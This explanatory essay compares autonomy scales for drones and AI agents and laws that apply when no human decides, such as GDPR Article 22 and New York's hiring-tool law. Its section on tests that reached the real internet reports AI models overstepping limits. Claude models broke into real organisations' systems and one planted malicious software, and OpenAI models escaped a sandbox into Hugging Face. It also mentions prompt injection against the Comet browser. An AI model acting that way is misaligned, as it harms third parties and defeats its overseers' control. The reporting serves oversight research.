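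*ALFUS* (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), developed from 2003 by a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), kept more of the detail. It rates a system on three axes: mission difficulty, environmental difficulty, and independence from people. Users can therefore rate one drone that needs no help with an easy task and another that needs some help with a hard one, without ranking either as more autonomous.

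Researchers often cite ALFUS, but none of the drone rules described here requires an ALFUS rating, probably mainly because it is hard to apply. Gyagenda and Roth object that ALFUS doesn't properly characterise tasks or environments, and that its metrics can't support mathematical analysis. Pittman criticises existing autonomy measures more broadly for needing details of a system's goals and design that an outside observer won't have. SORA, by contrast, needs a population map, an airspace chart and the drone's specifications, all of which an inspector can get.

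Even researchers who used ALFUS tended to go back to ranking autonomy on a single scale. Pittman describes a formula by Antsaklis that computes one ALFUS level, and a method by Meakin that uses only the ALFUS axis for independence from people.

JARUS published automation levels in 2023. They run from 0 (manual operation) through assisted operation, task reduction, supervised automation and management by exception to 5 (full automation). They describe how a person and a machine share a function, so one drone can have different levels for navigation and for avoiding traffic. The levels can help an inspector understand a design, but SORA, which the same group of regulators wrote, doesn't use them to calculate a flight's risk.

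### When the control link fails

SORA can give a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one the same level, even though they differ greatly in how much they depend on the control link. If the link fails, the remotely piloted drone loses its pilot, as a remotely controlled ship would. The autonomous drone may still finish its delivery, unless it needs the link for something else, such as information about nearby aircraft.

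DroneTalks' *The Air Risk Class (ARC)* points out that the air risk steps don't cover loss of the control link. EASA covers that in one of the 17 objectives instead. At level I, the operator doesn't have to show anything about the link. At levels II and III, the operator declares that the link is good enough and gives the pilot a way to monitor it, such as an alert when the signal weakens. At levels V and VI, the link must also use licensed radio frequencies, which are better protected from interference.

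These duties depend on the level rather than on how much the drone needs the link. An autonomous drone at level V must have a licensed frequency for a control link it may hardly use, while a drone that a person steers throughout may need only a basic link at level II. This makes some sense because a crash at level II would probably harm fewer people. But a rule about links would fit the hazard better if it also depended on what happens to the drone without one.

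A remotely piloted drone that loses its link depends on its own automation. Depending on its fallback, it might hover, return to its starting point or land. EASA counts a situation as a loss of control only if the outcome depends largely on luck or no contingency procedure can deal with it, so by this definition a drone that loses its link and lands safely as planned is still in control. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the crew should start emergency procedures, which may mean deliberately ending the flight.

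The automation doesn't always work. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to base automatically, but it flew into the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

The Washington Post reported in 2014 that more than 400 large US military drones had crashed in major accidents since 2001, and that control links had failed or been disrupted in more than a quarter of the worst crashes. Many of those drones flew long distances under satellite control, so the figure may not apply to small delivery drones. It also leaves out drones that lost their links and landed safely, so we can't estimate the risk of a lost link from it alone.

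### Who is responsible when no pilot steers

American law currently makes one person responsible for each small commercial drone flight. Under rules known as Part 107, a remote pilot in command must be able to direct the drone, even if software is steering. Someone must also keep the drone in sight, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants an exception.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules to make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, but it hasn't issued the final version. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule has been under White House review since 10 July and that the FAA's legal deadline is 7 December 2026.

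The proposal moves responsibility from an individual pilot to the company. The company would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for the safety of all its flights, and flight coordinators who monitor the drones and can intervene. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, because the FAA expects software to do the flying. A company could therefore use highly automated drones without having to treat someone as the pilot of each one. EASA also makes the operator responsible for safety, but it still provides for a remote pilot in command. It acknowledges, however, that some drones could fly without letting a pilot intervene.

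The FAA's draft also takes account of fleet size, which SORA's levels leave out. A delivery company could run up to 100 active drones under a permit but would need a certificate, with closer oversight, for a larger fleet.

The right-of-way provisions are among the most disputed. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft using airports or heliports, for the airspace around busier airports, and for the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. Whether a drone has the right of way would depend mainly on the other aircraft's equipment and location rather than on how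 autonomous the drone is.

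## Levels and profiles for AI agents

European regulators can rank drone flights by risk because they can look up a drone's size and the number of people below it. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can act as well as write. Agents act through *tools*, other software that can let them search the web, edit files, send email or pay a bill. Researchers who classify agents have mostly followed SAE's approach to cars and asked how much is left for a person to do.

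### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developer designed it to work without its user's involvement. It names each of its five levels after the role left to the user. Its example is an agent that writes a research report, but the levels apply equally well to programming. For instance, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a fault that makes an online shop charge some customers tax twice.

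| Level | User's role | How the job goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The programmer finds the fault and decides how to fix it. The agent explains a file or suggests a line of code, and changes nothing without approval. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the work. The programmer can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks how the shop treats refunds and which of two fixes the programmer prefers. The programmer can comment or pause it, but may not be able to take over. |
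| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone. It stops only if it is stuck, for example because it lacks a password, or to get consent before changing the live site. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes, tests and releases the fix. The programmer can read a log and switch the agent off. |

These levels are ordered. A level 4 agent contacts its user only when it is stuck or needs consent. Agents at lower levels do this too, but they also ask for advice or share the work. Swapping two of the numbers would lose this order, so the scale isn't nominal by Stevens's test.

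Feng and colleagues use "user" for either a person or an AI system that gives an agent a task. If an unsupervised level 5 agent directs a level 1 agent, the level 1 agent has an operator, but no human approves what it does. A regulator would therefore be wrong to assume that "level 1" means a person is in charge.

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from an agent's capability and its environment. A developer could build any of the five versions with the same model, the same tools and the same shop. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

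Design and capability are harder to separate when measuring an agent's level. Feng and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of tasks, at first with no help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. Otherwise a user gives it approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. An agent designed to wait for approval will fail the first round, but so will an agent that isn't good enough at the tasks. With easier tasks, the weak agent would get a higher level without being redesigned.

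They also propose *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit a working agent to an independent body, with evidence that it stays at or below a given level. The body would run its own tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool for changing databases, for example, would have to renew it. The certificate is similar to SAE's usage specification, which pairs a level with the conditions in which a feature works.

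A certificate wouldn't show how dangerous an agent is. Some AI companies treat a model's ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning its own money, as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent might fail such a test only because nobody was there to click "approve". In practice, its risks would be similar to those of a level 5 agent that passed. Feng and colleagues also leave open how to stop users from approving requests without thinking.

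### Other scales for agents

Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability or danger. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed a scale whose top level is AI as a fully autonomous agent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they suggested that systems would reach higher levels as AI became more capable. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues ranked agents on a scale whose top level is systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They concluded that risks to people increase as users give up more control.

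Researchers keep proposing new scales. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels, the highest for systems that can develop their own objectives. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts SAE's levels to information systems. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) ranks systems on seven dimensions and averages the ranks. It warns that averaging assumes equal gaps between levels and equal weights for the dimensions, neither of which has been established.

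*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from ExxonMobil with two scales. One rates what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, and the other what it may do, from A1 to A5. The capability rating sets a ceiling for the permission rating. Reviewers then choose a permitted level at which the risk is acceptable, so even a very capable agent may have to ask before it acts.

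The permission scale combines several properties that don't have to change together. As the level rises, people supervise less, the agent affects more of the organisation, and its actions become harder to undo. The order is also odd at the bottom, where A1 allows more direct action than A2. An A1 agent carries out small tasks when a person calls on it, while an A2 agent only gives advice.

### Profiles with four ratings

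Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each system four ratings instead of a single level. *Autonomy* uses a scale adapted from SAE's. *Efficacy* combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. *Goal complexity* is low for one simple aim and high for aims that the system has to break into parts and balance. *Generality* is the range of tasks it can handle. Each rating runs from 0 to 5, and they applied them to four systems:

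| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles form a partial order. Claude outranks both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo's car outranks AlphaGo. The other three pairs have no order until someone decides how much each dimension counts. For example, the car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but can do a narrower range of tasks.

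Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use each rating for a different purpose, so they don't need to decide this. Autonomy affects how closely people should monitor a system, and efficacy affects how strict its safety requirements should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the system is doing what people want. Generality helps show whether rules for one sector are enough.

Efficacy also has a hidden trade-off, between impact and environment. For any agent that can do more than observe, it combines three degrees of impact with three environments: simulated, mediated (where a person has to act on the system's output) and physical. Each step up on either adds a point, so an agent with full control of a simulation scores 3, the same as an agent with a slight effect on the physical world. SORA also trades one kind of step against another, but its steps have a roughly known size. Kasirzadeh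 and Gabriel have no such measurement and accept that the weights may need adjusting.

The three environments also leave out a common case. If an agent deletes files on another company's server, no person carries out the deletion and the agent doesn't handle a physical object.

A model's profile can change when a company gives it tools or memory, or connects it to a service with millions of users. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore see a case for regularly reassessing agents in each deployment.

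### Approval and reach

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use only two dimensions. They take the five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues and add five levels of agency, or reach, meaning what an agent can perceive and affect:

1. It works only on text that someone supplies.
2. It can use safe local tools.
3. It can read outside sources but can't change them.
4. It can make outside changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft.
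5. It can make outside changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment.

Levels 4 and 5 differ in reversibility, which Safin and Balta treat as a property of the action itself. For example, a manager's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover.

The two dimensions can point in opposite directions, as they do for these two invented agents:

| | Database agent | Reading agent |
|---|---|---|
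| What it can do | Delete a company's live customer database | Read public web pages and summarise them |
| Supervision | A person approves every step | None |
| Autonomy level | 1 | 5 |
| Reach level | 5 | 3 |

Neither agent outranks the other, but a scale of autonomy alone puts the reading agent four levels higher. Some made-up figures show why this could mislead a regulator. Suppose the database agent proposes a wrong deletion once in 1,000 steps, the person approving its steps catches 99% of these mistakes, and each one that gets through costs $1 million. The expected loss is

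1/1,000 × 1/100 × $1,000,000 = $10 per step.

If the reading agent makes a mistake on one page in 100, and each mistake costs $10, its expected loss is 10 cents per page. To bring the database agent down to 10 cents per step, the person would have to catch 99.99% of wrong deletions. A backup that cut the cost of a wrong deletion to $10,000 would have the same effect without better supervision. The reading agent could have the higher expected loss in other settings, for instance if a hospital used its summaries to set drug doses.

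This example doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues if they are comparing the same agent under more and less supervision. Letting the database agent act without approval would probably make it more dangerous. But a regulator who attaches duties to autonomy levels is comparing different agents, and the rule can fail in that comparison.

Safin and Balta consider both kinds of agent workable under strict rules. They call a system like the database agent a "Supertool", which they find acceptable because a person triggers each action. They call a system like the reading agent an "Autonomous Monitor", which can't alter any official record. They see the greatest obstacles for agents with wide reach and little supervision, and suggest narrowing an agent's reach as supervision decreases, or increasing supervision as its reach grows. For example, an agent could write its changes to a draft that a person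 then releases. Their case for the Supertool depends on people paying attention to what they approve.

Researchers have already worked with agents that have a low autonomy level but broad powers. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send email, run commands and manage files, but appeared to reach only level 2 on Mirsky's scale of 0 to 5. They fell short of level 3 because they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it to a person. Moving up to level 3 would therefore add a safety feature, as moving from degree 2 to degree 3 does in Rødseth's scheme for ships.

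### A framework that attaches controls to the levels

In July 2026, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published a method for sorting agents into three tiers. Reviewers choose one of the five autonomy levels and score the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity, the systems it can reach and, again, autonomy. The tiers work as follows:

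| Tier | When it applies | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every dimension scores 1 | Documentation, activity logs |
| 2 | The highest score is 2; autonomy level 3 or 4 can also raise a borderline case to this tier | Off-switch, closer monitoring |
| 3 | Any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at autonomy level 5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators |

The framework also uses an average score of 1.5 to separate Tiers 1 and 2, but this cutoff never changes an agent's tier. An agent can average 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or more, which already puts it above Tier 1.

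Liu and colleagues use the highest score because they think no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. SORA also takes the higher of two levels, but both come from estimates of physical danger. ARC counts a lack of supervision as a high risk regardless of what the agent can do.

The database agent and the reading agent therefore both fall in Tier 3, the first because its deletions are irreversible and the second because nobody supervises it. They would get the same kinds of controls, although only one can destroy anything. If the reading agent scored below 3 on everything except autonomy, its owner could move it to a lower tier by having a person approve each page, even if that person read none of them. Adding approvals wouldn't lower the database agent's tier, because its deletions would still be irreversible.

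In the framework's worked examples, reach and data can matter more than the autonomy level. A decision-support system at level 1 or 2 is in Tier 3 because some such systems use regulated data, while a purchasing agent at level 3 is only in Tier 2. Its tier looks wrong by the framework's own rules, which give agents that can fully execute transactions a 3 for "action authority". Liu and colleagues gave the purchasing agent a 1. They acknowledge that reviewers may score the same system differently.

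### One agent at several levels

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They relied on public information, such as developers' documents and demonstrations, and on corrections from the developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. They found different ranges for different kinds of agent:

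| Kind of agent | Number | Usual levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business agents, while someone sets them up | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| The same business agents in operation | 13 | 3 to 5 |

A single product can span most of the scale. In one chat assistant, an ordinary conversation is at level 1, while a "deep research" feature runs at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to automate office work, operates at levels 1 to 3 during set-up and at level 5 when a database change triggers it.

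Perplexity's Comet, an AI web browser, also reaches level 5. But Breeze mostly works inside a company's own databases, while Comet works on the open web, where security researchers found that attackers could give it commands through malicious pages. Published safety tests might help a buyer compare such products, but few exist. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy had published safety tests that covered the agent itself.

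The Index describes what products allow, while Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at what users choose. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users to approve every action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

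Such a user doesn't fit any of the five roles well. They approve nothing in advance, which suggests level 5, but they redirect the agent, which a level 5 observer can't do.

The amount of supervision also varies with the task. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that capability wasn't the only cause. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is partly a choice, though users make that choice as well as developers. A level on a product's label can therefore show its default or maximum autonomy, but not how much autonomy a particular customer gives it.

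Anthropic also took a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. It had Claude rate each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Some of the extreme groups were:

| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
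| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Routine checks on a computer system | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The chemical work got a higher risk rating than the system checks despite much closer supervision, so the contrast between the database agent and the reading agent also occurs in practice. The last row shows that high risk and high autonomy can occur together, though Anthropic thinks many of those actions were security tests.

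These examples can't show how autonomy affects risk in general. People may leave agents alone mainly when little can go wrong, which would hide any danger that autonomy adds. Claude's ratings could also be wrong, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether some of the actions were simulated. It estimated that only 0.8% of all actions were irreversible, but one of those could still do a lot of harm.

### Tests that reached the real internet

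Feng and colleagues thought that developers might be justified in building a level 5 agent for a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel were stricter, and would accept full autonomy only if the system was also reliably aligned with what people want and limited in its abilities. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some environments it had thought were closed were actually open.

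The environments were cybersecurity exercises built by another company, Irregular. Each model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic ran the exercises without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do.

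Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found in July that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident. Four models had broken into such systems in seven runs in total, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

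In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site where programmers get code. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The model worked for hours without human input, under the same oversight as in a properly sealed test. Only its reach had changed. On Safin and Balta's scale, it should have been at level 2, with safe local tools, but it was at level 5. An autonomy certificate for the sealed environment would no longer have been valid, but nobody would have known to withdraw it, because neither company had noticed the open connection.

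In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed its view in September after more detailed analysis, and now attributes the models' behaviour to two forms of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm to finish the task.

To test this, Anthropic reran the models from points partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had stopped on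 its own after concluding that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Agents with the same supervision and reach can therefore differ a lot in how dangerous they are, and neither of Safin and Balta's dimensions accounts for this. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

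Anthropic found no sign that the models in the original incidents had hidden what they did or pursued goals beyond the exercise, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Because it was judging its own products, it also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Some incidents of this kind didn't involve a mistaken connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access. Anthropic also recounts that in July several OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unlike a drone, which can't make itself heavier during a flight, a capable agent may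 be able to extend its own reach, so a regulator can't assume that the developer's list of tools covers everything the agent could affect.

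## Laws that apply only when no human decides

Some laws use an autonomy scale with only two levels. Either a person takes part in a decision, or a machine makes it alone. Extra duties apply only when the machine decides alone. These laws mostly cover decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends them money or an employer hires them.

The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

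Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that are fully automated and have a significant effect. If a person makes the decision, the rule doesn't apply, even if someone loses their home as a result. In Liu and colleagues' framework for AI agents, by contrast, one high score is enough to put an agent in the top tier.

Suppose a bank's software turns down 500 loan applications a day, and the bank pays a clerk to click "confirm" on each one. At five seconds per click, the job takes about 42 minutes a day. Every applicant gets the same answer as before, but on a literal reading Article 22 no longer applies.

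European regulators reject that reading. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and rule out token gestures. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. But drivers had to sue before a court examined what Uber's staff did. Someone who gets a refusal letter can't tell how long the clerk spent on the decision.

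### When a credit score is the decision

The human reviewer may also work for a different company from the one that runs the software. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in December 2023, in its first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

SCHUFA, a private German company, scores how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her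 complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation, and SCHUFA's was fully automated. The score also affected people significantly, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when it was too low.

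The judges also worried that the law could be circumvented. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its logic, because it hadn't decided anything. The bank couldn't explain SCHUFA's logic either, because it generally didn't know it.

The duty to comply therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender, according to Bird & Bird's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. If the score has already settled the matter, Article 22 still covers it even when a bank clerk is involved. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that Hamburg's data protection authority quickly saw a wider consequence, because companies often use AI systems that prepare decisions much as credit agencies do. In February 2025 the CJEU built on the ruling in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, holding that people can demand an understandable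 explanation of how such a system used their data.

The CJEU left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful and sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to settle whether German law provides a valid exemption, as the law firm Michalsons explains. It also left open how strongly a lender has to draw on a score for the score to count as a decision. One bank might reject everyone below a cut-off, while another treats the score as one factor among ten. The same score could then be a decision at the first bank and only information at the second, so SCHUFA would need to know how its customers use its scores to know its own duties.

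In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would have let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the change appears to be missing from national governments' draft compromise of February 2026, which suggests that they agreed with the objection. The European Parliament also has to approve any final text. The Commission's version kept the word "solely", so it wouldn't have closed the gap for nominal reviewers.

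The United Kingdom changed its own version of the law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", which puts the European regulators' view into statute.

### How much a hiring tool counts

New York City's threshold depends on how much weight software has in a decision. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. Employers who use one must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates.

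The audit compares how often a tool advances people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits "substantially assist or replace" to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. A tool that only screens applications at an early stage can still count, so the rule covers more than fully automated hiring.

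The weight test has odd results. Suppose one employer gives a tool's score 20% of the weight and eight other criteria 10% each, while another gives the score 45% and an interview 55%. The first needs an audit because no other criterion has as much weight as the score. The second gives the score more than twice as much weight but doesn't need an audit unless it uses the score to overrule its interviewers. An employer at 51% could drop to 49% and avoid the audit with almost no change in whom it hires. Within weeks, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) noticed that employers appeared free to skip the audit outside the three situations.

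For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for the audits on the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might have used no such tool, or might have decided that its tool didn't count for enough. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Of 26 employers who answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit along with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. (The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so other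 kinds of employer may behave differently.)

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but they may be the more favorable ones. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and kept it private.

A longer search found more audits, but they still covered few employers. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits in 44 reports up to November 2024. It found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that over 98% used applicant tracking software. Such software often includes automated screening, but the law doesn't cover every kind.

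Weak enforcement is another explanation for the low numbers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city promised to improve, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner. Better enforcement would catch employers who misapply the weight test, but the law still wouldn't cover employers who stay just outside it.

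### California's narrower wording

The California Privacy Protection Agency started with a broad definition of automated decisionmaking technology and ended up with one close to Article 22. An earlier version, in *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, included technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, even spreadsheet formulas if a business used them to choose whom to fire. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), wanted to limit the right to opt out to decisions made "without human involvement".

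The final rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. They define human involvement more strictly than Article 22 does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses that don't meet this standard must notify people, let them opt out in many cases, and explain how they used the technology.

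Critics warned the California Privacy Protection Agency that firms would add minimal human review, as they believed employers had done in New York. The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that firms cannot "self-certify out of coverage" and that reviewers must spend the time the analysis needs. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, nevertheless describes sufficient human involvement as a way to avoid "burdensome compliance activities". The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and the duties for automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025).

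California's governor signed SB 947, a separate law on discipline and dismissal, on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes two thresholds. Employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system, and if they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) adds that this person must use information from outside the system and that the law starts on 1 July 2027.

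| Rule | When its duties apply | What takes a system outside them |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision | A reviewer with real power to change it |
| New York, Local Law 144 | A hiring tool outweighs every other factor, or overrules them | Another factor with equal or greater weight |
| California privacy rules | A business makes a significant decision without human involvement | A reviewer who understands and analyses the output |
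| California, SB 947 (review duty) | An employer relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss | Less reliance on the software |

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

California's privacy agency justified its threshold by calling decisions without human involvement a "higher-risk" use. That is true only if human reviewers catch enough of the software's mistakes, and experiments give reasons to doubt that they do.

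Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested this for hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

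Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 50 suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

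Reviewers do better in some settings. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had given staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them, which may explain why they did better than people judging an AI system's advice in an experiment. If so, requiring outside information, as SB 947 does, is more useful than requiring only a reviewer.

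People also don't always defer to software more than to other people. In three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants (the last group were civil servants), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. But this doesn't show that the participants could tell good advice from bad.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. He argued that nominal oversight also makes matters worse, because it lets governments adopt faulty algorithms and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. His objection applies both to laws that exempt systems with a human reviewer and to laws that require a reviewer, as the EU AI Act does for some systems.

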